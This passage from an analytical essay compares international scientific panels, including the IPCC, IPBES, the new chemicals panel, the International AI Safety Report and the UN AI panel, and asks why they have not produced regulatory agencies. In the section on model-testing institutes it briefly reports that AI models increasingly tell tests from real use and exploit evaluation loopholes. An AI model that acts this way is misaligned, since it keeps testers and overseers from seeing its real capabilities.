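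The branch did affect how countries counted their emissions. In 2008 it suspended Greece from carbon trading for about seven months because of faults in the country's system for compiling its emissions inventory. Teams of experts had reviewed the inventory, a form of inspection that concentrated on records and calculations and did not involve searching factories for undeclared emissions.

The Clean Development Mechanism's board worked more like a licensing office. A company that captured methane from a landfill in Brazil, for example, could earn credits for the emissions it avoided, and an industrialised country could buy them to help meet its target. The board decided whether the project qualified and how many credits it earned. Its decisions mattered to investors, but it had no authority over a landfill whose owner did not want credits.

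Some chemical factories earned large numbers of credits by destroying the HFC-23 they produced. Critics argued that the credits encouraged factories to produce more of the gas in order to destroy it, and the board tightened its method for awarding them in 2011. The board could refuse credits for destroying HFC-23, but it had no power to forbid a factory to release the gas.

The IPCC contributed to these bodies mainly by supplying methods for counting emissions. The 1992 convention required countries to compile emissions inventories with comparable methods, and the panel offered those it was already developing with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Kyoto then required industrialised countries to use methods that the IPCC had accepted. The protocol also used the panel's estimates of how strongly each gas warms the climate,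 which let a country combine methane and carbon dioxide in a single total. The enforcement branch needed these common units and methods to compare a country's emissions with its target.

This makes the IPCC a forerunner in a limited sense. Bodies with operational powers adopted its methods, as the test ban organisation adopted the seismologists' methods, but the IPCC did not supply their staff or design their powers. Governments wanted the credit market because it made targets cheaper to meet. The market grew out of a 1997 Brazilian proposal for a fund that industrialised countries would pay into if they missed their targets. Governments with binding targets would have needed some accounting method anyway, and the OECD could probably have produced one without the IPCC, although developing countries might have trusted it less.

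### Why no agency regulates emissions

Much of the difference between ozone and climate comes from the cost of acting and the number of people who would bear it. A handful of companies made most CFCs, but carbon dioxide comes from power stations, vehicles, factories and homes in every country. Agrawala points out that a serious response might require governments to restructure their energy sectors. UNEP's Peter Usher, who had advised Tolba on ozone, told Agrawala that "climate change was born in politics", whereas politics had caught up with ozone eventually.

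The difficulty of measuring emissions is a weaker explanation for the lack of an international regulatory agency. Robbie Andrew, a Norwegian emissions researcher interviewed for Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the US withdrawal from the climate bodies, calls it "relatively straightforward" to estimate carbon dioxide from energy use when detailed energy data are available. Emissions from farming and land-use change, and of other greenhouse gases, are much harder to estimate. If governments had wanted an agency, it could therefore have started with fossil fuels.

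Large emitters had reasons not to want an international agency with authority over emissions. American opponents of Kyoto objected that it set no targets for China and India, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Developing countries pointed out that industrialised countries had produced most past emissions. Oil exporters expected to lose income from almost any effective limit. Such an agency would have had to decide how to divide the cuts among these countries, a question governments had failed to settle among themselves.

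The IPCC's ban on policy advice is a weaker explanation. The scientists and energy experts who met in 1987 and 1988 recommended limits, but no government adopted a treaty based on them. The ozone panels also leave decisions to governments, yet their findings have repeatedly led to stricter rules. If the IPCC had recommended a world climate agency, its member governments would probably have removed the recommendation.

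The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target, which largely explains why the agreement's committee cannot punish anyone. Michael Gerrard, an American law professor, told Carbon Brief that President Obama had treated the agreement as not needing the Senate's consent because it imposed no binding legal obligations on the United States. Binding targets would have meant seeking a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which Obama had little chance of winning. Letting countries choose their own targets was partly a way to include a very large emitter whose legislature would not accept anything stricter. The weak compliance rules therefore seem to have followed from cost and state interests.

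### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The IPCC began its seventh assessment in July 2023, and governments soon agreed to publish the final synthesis report in 2029. They have not agreed when to publish the three working group reports. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the next one ends at a climate conference in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by then.

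According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted this schedule. They argue that a slower schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing drafts and let more countries take part. Their argument has some substance, since the panel chose its authors only in August 2025 and small government offices have to review thousands of pages. But some of these countries also sell or depend heavily on fossil fuels, and a later report would put less pressure on the stocktake.

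The IPCC's October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without agreement on the timetable for its reports. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four remaining options. Under two of them, all three reports would come out between April and October 2028. A third would delay the report on reducing emissions until February 2029, and the fourth would delay both that report and the one on the effects of climate change until mid-2029. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so even the fastest options would deliver only the physical science report before then. Under those options, the other two reports could still inform the political talks at the end of that year.

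The Addis Ababa meeting also failed to settle the budget, which left the panel with what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting calls a "serious funding crisis". Governments met again online in December and approved a budget for 2027, but postponed the decision on the timetable to a March session in Singapore. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had said in April that publishing by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the panel's announcement of the deal "optimistic" and even "misleading". He agreed that work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions".

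Complaints about timing date back to at least 1994, when Raúl Estrada Oyuela, then chair of the climate negotiations, said publicly that the IPCC might not deliver its findings when negotiators needed them. The panel responded with shorter reports on specific questions. Shorter reports help less now, because the delay comes from governments that disagree about whether the findings should arrive in time. In 1997 Agrawala suggested letting a large majority approve a summary, so that one or two governments could not hold up the rest, but the panel still decides by consensus.

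### The US withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw the country from 66 international bodies. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), covers the IPCC, IPBES (the equivalent panel for biodiversity) and the framework convention on climate change. It does not list UNSCEAR or the IPCC's two parent organisations, WMO and UNEP.

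A government cannot formally resign from the IPCC, because any member of the UN or WMO may take part. It can only stop attending sessions, nominating authors and contributing money. The United States had already done all three in 2025. That March, it missed a plenary session for the first time since the panel began, and NASA ended its contract to run the support office for the working group on reducing emissions.

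The loss of US funding is serious. Carbon Brief calculates that the United States has provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, or roughly $67 million, more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor. It gave nothing in 2025. Other countries made up for a similar cut in 2017, but this time contributions were already falling.

The loss of expertise has been smaller so far. Fifty-five of the seventh assessment's authors work at American institutions, which nominated them without the government's help. Universities and charities are raising money for their travel. If the US government stays away from the approval sessions, it will have no say over the wording of the summaries. It could return simply by sending a delegation.

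Leaving the treaties has clearer legal consequences. The US exit from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and its exit from the framework convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether a president can leave it without asking the Senate. Joanna Depledge, a researcher on climate negotiations, told Carbon Brief that the step was "symbolically and politically huge" but would make little practical difference because the administration had already stopped taking part. Leaving the convention will end the country's duty to report its emissions. The US had already failed to report them in 2025, and no international body had the power to make it comply.

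## Biodiversity and chemicals: panels created after the treaties

The IPCC began work before there was a climate treaty. For biodiversity and chemicals, governments adopted treaties first and created an international scientific panel for each decades later.

| Agreed | Biodiversity | Chemicals and waste |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | CITES, on trade in endangered species | – |
| 1989 | – | Basel Convention, on shipping hazardous waste between countries |
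| 1992 | Convention on Biological Diversity | – |
| 1998 | – | Rotterdam Convention, on trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides |
| 2001 | – | Stockholm Convention, on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment |
| 2012 | **Scientific panel: IPBES** | – |
| 2013 | – | Minamata Convention, on mercury |
| 2025 | – | **Scientific panel: ISP-CWP** |

### The wildlife treaties

CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, has the strongest enforcement powers of the biodiversity agreements. It prohibits most international commercial trade in the species at greatest risk, such as tigers. For many more species, the exporting country must issue a permit, and its scientific authority must first advise that the export will not harm the species' survival. The parties can change the lists of species by a two-thirds vote, but a government may opt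 out of a listing. If a country keeps breaking the rules, a committee of governments can recommend that the others suspend trade with it in listed species.

Experts did help bring about CITES. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, called for such a treaty in 1963. It also publishes the Red List, an inventory of species and their risk of extinction. But IUCN openly campaigned for conservation, so it was closer to one of Haas's epistemic communities than to an assessment body.

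The Convention on Biological Diversity covers much more than CITES but requires less of its members. They must draw up national strategies and report on their progress, but many of their other duties apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate". The convention's scientific advisory body is made up of government representatives, and its meetings often resemble negotiations.

Scientists twice tried to provide a fuller assessment from outside the convention. Its parties largely ignored the first attempt, the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995. The second was the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, which the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, called for in 2000. More than 1,300 experts worked on it. In 2005 they reported that people were degrading or overusing about 60 per cent of the "ecosystem services" they had examined, meaning the benefits people get from nature, such as fresh water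 and pollination. Representatives of the biodiversity treaties sat on the assessment's board, but governments did not approve its findings, and no permanent body existed to update them.

### What governments agreed in Busan

In 2002 the convention's parties promised to slow the loss of biodiversity significantly by 2010, but they failed. In June 2010 governments met in Busan, South Korea, for the last of three meetings on whether to create a permanent panel. UNEP's *Report of the third ad hoc intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder meeting* (2010) records that the South Korean environment minister, Lee Maanee, thought the parties might have met the target if crucial messages had reached policymakers. He wanted a body that could speak about biodiversity with the authority of the IPCC. Achim Steiner, the head of UNEP, also wanted it to help developing countries build their own expertise.

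The governments agreed to create the panel, although one representative asked for more analysis first. They gave it four functions and limited each of them.

| Function | What the panel does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Reviews existing knowledge about the whole world, a region or a topic | Member governments choose the topics |
| Knowledge generation | Identifies gaps and encourages scientists and funders to fill them | It may not carry out new research itself |
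| Policy support | Identifies methods and tools that decision makers can use | It may not prescribe policies |
| Capacity building | Supports training and other needs, especially in developing countries | It pays only for needs directly related to its own work |

Under its founding text, the panel also had to be "mindful of the respective mandates" of the existing treaties. The treaties' governing bodies could send it requests, but it would have no part in checking whether countries complied. It would generally decide by consensus and rely on voluntary contributions. Governments evidently wanted better advice for the existing treaties without creating a body that would compete with them.

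Governments formally established the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in Panama City in April 2012. Its procedures, including line-by-line approval of summaries, resemble the IPCC's.

### One million species

In its best-known finding, IPBES concluded that around one million animal and plant species were threatened with extinction, many of them within decades. The finding comes from its *Global Assessment*, which governments approved in Paris in May 2019, after the parties to the biodiversity convention had asked for such an assessment.

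Nobody has counted these species, and scientists have not even described most of them. The authors extrapolated from the groups that experts had studied:

1. They started from an estimate that about 8.1 million animal and plant species exist, of which 5.5 million are insects.
2. In the groups that IUCN's experts had assessed thoroughly, an average of around 25 per cent of species were threatened. Applied to the 2.6 million species that are not insects, this gives 650,000.
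3. Much less is known about insects, so the authors used a tentative figure of 10 per cent, which gives 550,000.
4. The total is 1.2 million, which they reported as "around 1 million".

The result depends heavily on the share of insects assumed to be threatened. The total would be about 925,000 if that share were 5 per cent and 1.75 million if it were 20 per cent. The well-studied groups may also differ from the rest. Even so, the estimate is a reasonable guide to the scale of the problem, provided readers understand "threatened" to mean at high risk of extinction, not certain to die out.

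In December 2022 the convention's parties adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which sets four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030. Its opening section cites the assessment's estimate of a million threatened species and repeats its ranking of the main causes of biodiversity loss: changes in the use of land and sea, direct exploitation such as fishing and hunting, climate change, pollution and invasive species. Several of the targets address individual causes from this list.

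IPBES therefore described the problem that the framework addresses, but it did not cause governments to negotiate one. Their previous targets were due to expire in 2020, and they had set up talks on a replacement in November 2018, six months before the assessment came out. The best-known target, to conserve 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030, owed more to a campaign by conservation groups and a coalition of governments. The estimate of a million threatened species also has no legal function. No country has to save a particular share of those species, whereas the ozone treaty uses scientists' figures to calculate how much of a chemical a country may consume.

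### Who checks the framework

The framework is a decision of the conference of the parties, not a treaty. Its targets are collective, so no single country has to conserve 30 per cent of its own territory. The binding duties come from the 1992 convention, which requires each party to have a national strategy and report on what it has done. In 2022 the parties agreed to align these strategies with the framework and to use common indicators in their reports.

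The parties then review the world's progress together. They agreed that the reviews would respect national sovereignty and not be punitive. No international official can inspect a protected area or reject a weak national plan. Two supplementary treaties, on genetically modified organisms and on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, have compliance committees, but these mostly advise and help countries that fall behind.

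The first global review took place in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. A progress report prepared for the meeting found that the world was off track to meet the 23 targets, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Xinhua's *Yerevan Pathway charts course for biodiversity action, but challenges remain* (2026) reports that developed countries had also failed to provide the $20 billion a year they had promised developing countries by 2025. Governments and funds announced nearly $2 billion in new money at the conference.

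The parties responded with the "Yerevan Pathway", a list of priorities that includes reforming harmful subsidies and strengthening monitoring and review but sets no new targets. Varshney (2026) remarks in *CBD COP17* that countries are better at setting targets than at meeting them. The parties will next meet in Ecuador in 2028, two years before the deadline.

This record gives little support to Lee's hope that governments would do better once the crucial messages reached them. By 2022 they had approved a prominent assessment and quoted it in their own decision, but four years later they were still behind. Money and competing uses for land seem to be larger obstacles than a lack of information.

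### A panel for chemicals

Chemicals had even more binding rules before they had a panel, and the treaties have their own procedures for turning evidence into rules. Under the Rotterdam Convention, governments give notice when they ban or severely restrict a chemical, and a committee of experts reviews the notices and can recommend adding the chemical to the treaty's list. If the parties agree, exporters must respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it. In September 2026 the committee was due to consider up to 22 notices covering eight chemicals, including the weedkiller atrazine, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)* (2026). The Stockholm Convention has a similar committee for chemicals that its parties may ban outright.

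These committees deal with a few substances at a time, whereas some 350,000 chemicals are in commercial use, most with little or no safety data. *A new intergovernmental science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution (ISP-CWP)* (2025), by two representatives of the Royal Society of Chemistry, a British scientific body that lobbied for a broader panel, describes the existing treaties as fragmented and dates complaints about the lack of scientific advice back to at least 2005. In 2020 Robert Watson, who had chaired both the IPCC and IPBES and been a vice-chair of the Busan meeting, presented a report on the options. Experience was passing from one assessment body to the next, though none had become an agency.

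The UN Environment Assembly, a meeting of all UN member states, decided in March 2022 that there should be a panel. Negotiators missed their deadline of the end of 2024 and finished in Punta del Este, Uruguay, on 20 June 2025. The new body is called the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution (ISP-CWP). It has five functions:

- looking ahead for emerging problems, or "horizon scanning"
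- assessing current issues
- providing up-to-date information
- helping countries to share information
- building capacity through all of its other work

The panel is also meant to support the existing treaties. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, told negotiators that the panel was not a treaty and would impose no obligations on states, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025). The talks were still difficult, and the founding document still has disputed passages in square brackets, including a reference in the panel's objective to protecting human health and the environment.

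### A first session without rules

The panel's first session, in Geneva from 2 to 6 February 2026, drew more than 700 participants, including delegates from 127 member governments. The delegates elected a chair, Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile, and most of the other officers. They settled 12 of the 50 draft rules of procedure but could not agree on the rest, so they never formally opened the meeting or adopted an agenda. They also failed to set up a trust fund or choose between Geneva and Nairobi for the secretariat.

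Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) traces much of the deadlock to an election. Eastern European countries had nominated more candidates than they had seats, and Russia opposed any vote that its nominee might lose. Colombia proposed borrowing the UN Environment Assembly's rules for the rest of the session, which would have allowed decisions on the fund and the secretariat. Many members agreed, but Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Asia-Pacific group, Russia, Brazil and several others opposed the proposal because they wanted the panel to finish its own rules first.

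The Bulletin mentions wider international tensions and the possibility that some opponents wanted to weaken research that could harm their industries, but says it was unclear where the blame lay. The dispute shows that governments can fight hard over a body that has no power over them. Several of the disputed rules would affect the panel's independence, including those on whether expert committees may meet in private and how easily outside observers may take part.

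Álvarez Pérez held an informal meeting on the rules in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October, with participants from 90 member governments and the European Union. Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* (2026) announces an online session on the results for 14 December. The panel's first session has not yet resumed, and the panel still has no work programme. One observer in Geneva thought a first assessment in 2030 would be very ambitious.

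### Little room for a new agency

Neither panel has led to a regulatory agency, and neither had much opportunity to. Governments that wanted tighter control of ivory or a pesticide could add it to an existing treaty's list through that treaty's committees and meetings. Governments also designed both panels to serve the existing treaties and their committees. The chemicals panel has not yet assessed anything, so it offers no evidence on whether assessment leads to regulation.

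IPBES is a better test because the biodiversity treaties leave large gaps. Governments could have used its 2019 assessment to argue for a body that reviews national plans and penalises countries that neglect them. In 2022 they chose reviews without penalties, and in 2026 they kept that approach. One likely reason is that protecting biodiversity affects how a country uses its farmland, forests and fisheries, and few governments want outsiders to have authority over these. Governments would probably have objected even without a treaty.

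It is hard to tell how much the objection mattered, because the convention already existed and strengthening it was always the easier course. Where no treaty exists, governments that accept a panel's findings and want common rules have no convention to strengthen, so they must decide who will apply those rules. The lack of a biodiversity or chemicals agency is therefore only weak evidence about what panels might lead to in fields without a treaty.

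## The International AI Safety Report

There is no worldwide treaty on artificial intelligence. The field's first international scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as chatbots and coding agents. In it, experts describe what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how well the available protections work. Governments asked for the report at a summit in November 2023, and two full editions have appeared since.

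### An "IPCC for AI"

The idea of copying the IPCC was already several years old. In December 2018 Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The United States was wary at first, and the plan became the Global Partnership on AI, which opened in 2020 with a secretariat at the OECD. The partnership ran projects and expert working groups but did not produce regular assessments of the whole field.

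Interest revived after ChatGPT came out. In an October 2023 Financial Times article, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an expert panel on AI safety inspired by the IPCC. A week later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also cited the IPCC when he promised to propose a global expert panel at his upcoming AI Safety Summit.

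The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The chair's statement on the second day, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), records that the countries had "agreed to support" an international, independent and inclusive report. As host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it.

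The UK government said that the IPCC helped inspire the report's guiding principles. The report adopted the IPCC's rule against recommending policies but left out the stage at which governments approve the text.

### Who controls the text

The rules for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the chair far more authority than anyone has at the IPCC.

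| Decision | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governments approve an outline | The chair decides, with advice |
| Authors | Governments and organisations nominate them, and an elected bureau chooses | The chair appoints them |
| Disagreements | Delegates negotiate until nobody objects | The chair decides, and members of the advisory panel may have their dissent noted |
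| Final text | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the full report | The chair decides |

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates one member, and the EU, the OECD and the UN each have a seat. The panel comments on drafts but has no veto. Not all of its members are independent scientists. In the July 2025 list published in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, more than half of the named members worked for governments or international organisations, and Japan's nominee was the chief technology officer of Sony.

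The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed much the same procedure. A team of more than 30 people wrote it, and over 100 experts contributed in all. Outside specialists read early drafts. Companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and the advisory panel then reviewed a combined draft. The writing team decided which comments to accept and, under Bengio's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content.

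The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the web page that announced the first full edition, went further, saying there had been "no industry or government influence over the content". This is too strong, because officials and companies commented on the drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the second edition. Officials and companies could influence the report by persuading the writers, but they could not block a finding.

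Giving one person so much authority also makes that person's opinions matter. Bengio has warned that AI could threaten human survival, while Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, has dismissed such fears. Bengio included people who disagree with him. Sayash Kapoor, a writer of the second edition, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are well known for arguing that people exaggerate how suddenly AI will change the world. Even so, a government that dislikes the findings could attribute them to the chair's opinions more plausibly than it could at the IPCC.

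### Faster reports, weaker commitments

| Date | Publication | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report, presented at the Seoul summit | Capabilities, risks and ways to reduce them |
| January 2025 | First full report, presented at the Paris summit | The same, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
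| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full report, published before the Delhi summit | Risks at the frontier of AI capabilities |

The interim report came out about six months after the Bletchley summit, and the first full report less than fifteen months after the summit. The IPCC is now spending about six years on its seventh assessment, though it produced its first report in under two years, before it had adopted most of its rules. A meeting to approve a summary usually lasts only a week or two, but governments cause longer delays when they disagree about the outline or the timetable, as they have over the seventh assessment. The AI report's procedure gives governments no opportunity to delay it in this way.

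AI also changes too quickly for slow assessments to be much use. The second edition found that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Bengio wrote in the foreword to the first update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that one publication a year could not keep pace with a field that sometimes changes significantly within weeks. The writers therefore issued two short updates that autumn. The 2024 rules also allow them to cite high-quality research that has not been peer reviewed. This keeps the report current, but more of its evidence may later prove wrong.

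The drawback of this speed is that governments are not committed to the findings as they are to an IPCC summary. The AI report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even of Bengio and the other contributors. A minister can therefore praise the report at a summit and ignore it afterwards without contradicting anything the government has approved.

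That makes the report a less useful basis for a treaty. Members of the AI panel read the drafts and are supposed to promote the findings at home, so they may become more willing to negotiate, as officials in the early IPCC did. But the panel has only one nominee per country, a much smaller group than the delegations that argue over an IPCC summary, and some of the nominees have no role in government.

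The second edition describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report can narrow the uncertainty but cannot resolve the dilemma, and governments that want to wait can cite the remaining gaps in the evidence, which it sets out in detail.

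### A summit promise and a British budget

The report is based on a political promise made at a summit. It has no treaty or assembly of member states, and no country is obliged to fund it. The IPCC and IPBES also rely on voluntary contributions, but their member governments meet regularly to agree budgets and work programmes. The AI report depends mainly on one country.

Britain appears to pay much of the cost. It commissioned the report and owns the copyright, and inquiries go to an address at its technology ministry. Of the 14 secretariat staff named in the second edition, nine worked for Britain's AI Security Institute and five for Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The Labour government kept the project going after it replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024.

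In early 2025 Britain agreed with the other countries to provide the secretariat until they found "a suitable long-term international home". Bengio was to remain chair for that year and went on to lead the 2026 edition. These arrangements include no date or guaranteed funding for a third edition. The summits are not a secure home for the report either. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* notes that they have hosts through 2028 but rely on informal governance, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas set by each host. A host with little interest in safety could give the report less attention.

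A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute in Washington, credited the International AI Safety Report with achieving a lot in a short time but said that it had a narrow scope, a limited set of participants and a short mandate. By then the UN was planning its own assessment. Bengio now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The second edition of the International AI Safety Report left out subjects such as bias and privacy, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

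### The missing American endorsement

The United States supported the first full edition but not the second. A lawyer from the US Department of Commerce was still on the advisory panel's list in July 2025. The list in the 2026 edition includes 29 countries, but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US had given feedback on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

The US government did not explain its decision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it opposed letting international bodies create frameworks for governing AI, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In January 2026, President Trump ordered US withdrawal from the IPCC and dozens of other organisations. The decision therefore looks more like part of a general retreat from international bodies than an objection to particular findings,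 although the report recommends no policies and so is hardly a governance framework.

The US government's absence did little damage to the report itself. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Princeton helped to write it, and the largest American AI companies reviewed it. Because publication did not require consensus, the US government could not delay it by staying out. Its absence would matter much more if governments tried to turn the findings into common rules, because many of the leading developers are American companies.

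### Who has used the findings

A citation shows that someone knew about the report, but not that it changed a decision. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, lists the second edition in a footnote together with the UN panel's preliminary report.

The findings have had a more definite use in planning research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) synthesizes research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and similar documents, and dozens of researchers, companies and officials then commented on the synthesis. Its priorities are not binding, and it is not quite independent evidence of the report's influence, because Bengio sat on its steering committee with Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, all three of whom were senior advisers to the report's second edition.

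Two people link the report to binding law in the European Union. Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the report, each chaired one of the four expert groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. They brought much of the same knowledge to both jobs. However, the EU had adopted the Act, which called for such a code, before the first full report came out, and both experts were prominent enough that the EU might well have chosen them without their work on the report.

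Company safety policies raise a similar problem of timing. According to the second edition, 12 companies published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025, explaining how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. It adds that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some risk management practices legally required. But Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, so the practice did not originate with the report. The report did help spread knowledge of the practice among governments, which may have made it easier to write into law.

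Bengio expected little immediate effect on treaties. In an interview about the second edition, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said he hoped the Delhi summit would help countries coordinate informally. Speaking as a researcher and not as chair, he added that countries have a rational interest in an agreement that makes their rivals follow rules too, and cited the management of nuclear risks as a precedent. That precedent supports his point about interests, but it gives less reason to think that a scientific assessment would bring about such an agreement, because governments had endorsed the IAEA before UNSCEAR existed.

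### The institutes that test models

The writers of the International AI Safety Report have minimal powers. They review published evidence and can ask a developer for information, but the developer can refuse. They have no right to examine a company's models, records or premises.

National testing institutes come closer to a technical monitoring system. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, at the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as participants in a separate session on testing models. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not on this list.

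The report's secretariat and the British testers have worked in the same institute from the start. In early 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report* recorded that the institute had published the International AI Safety Report's principles and had begun testing advanced systems before their release. The secretariat can therefore easily consult the testers. But the institute would run its tests even without the report, and the report's writers do not design or operate them. The Group of Scientific Experts, by contrast, designed and tried out the seismic network that the test ban organisation later took over.

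Other countries set up similar institutes, and in November 2024 they formed an international network. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first meeting, hosted by the United States, with delegates from seven other countries and the EU. They pledged $11 million for research on protections against deepfakes and fraud, and together evaluated a model in several languages. The joint evaluation somewhat resembles the seismologists' early trials, but China was again absent, whereas the seismic group included both sides of the Cold War.

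AI evaluations are also less dependable than seismic monitoring. The second edition reports that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss a dangerous capability. Seismologists had trouble telling explosions from earthquakes, but measuring the ground's movement did not change it.

Outside testers also need the developer's consent to test most of the strongest American models, which run only on computers that their developers control. By contrast, a seismometer in Norway can record a Russian explosion without Russia's permission, and anyone can download and test an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. *The Paris Summit*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank EPC, describes the institutes as "not strictly able to regulate", and developers have given the British institute early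 access voluntarily.

That access also depended on the US government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. An official said the request applied "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model to a set of American organisations without giving it to the British testers.

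The administration reversed the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters summary of a report in the Telegraph. On 9 October, a new US task force had told developers that they must report security incidents involving their models. This is a step towards a right to collect data, but only for one national government. In November, Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that the American testing centre had no leader and was moving closer to the White House. To test the leading American models before release, an international body would need the companies' cooperation and, judging by the September request, Washington's as well.

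## The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer legal basis than the International AI Safety Report, which exists because governments made a promise at a summit. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states have a vote, created the panel by resolution in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. The panel cannot require a government or a company to do anything. By late September it had published a preliminary report on AI as a whole and a brief on a security incident at OpenAI.

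### What the resolution allows

Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the panel to an advisory body on AI that reported to the UN Secretary-General. The advisers spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions and concluded that governments needed a common set of facts. In September 2024 governments agreed to create the panel as part of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. They settled the details in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

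| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Task | Review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| Publications | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary |
| Scope | Non-military uses only |
| Reporting | Present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and update the General Assembly up to twice a year |
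| Organisation | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, up to three vice-chairs, and working groups as needed |
| Funding | Staff support from existing UN resources, plus voluntary contributions that the UN must make public |

The panel relies on other people's research and does not test AI models itself. It may consult outside experts informally, but has no right to obtain information from states or companies. Governments have no part in approving its text.

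The same resolution created the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss AI policy. It cannot adopt rules, and its usual output is a summary by its two co-chairs. The ozone panels, by contrast, report to a meeting of governments that can change binding limits.

The exclusion of military AI grew stricter during the negotiations. An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the commitments in the Global Digital Compact. The next draft excluded military development and use of AI from the resolution. By 17 July, the text also applied this exclusion to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and governments kept this wording.

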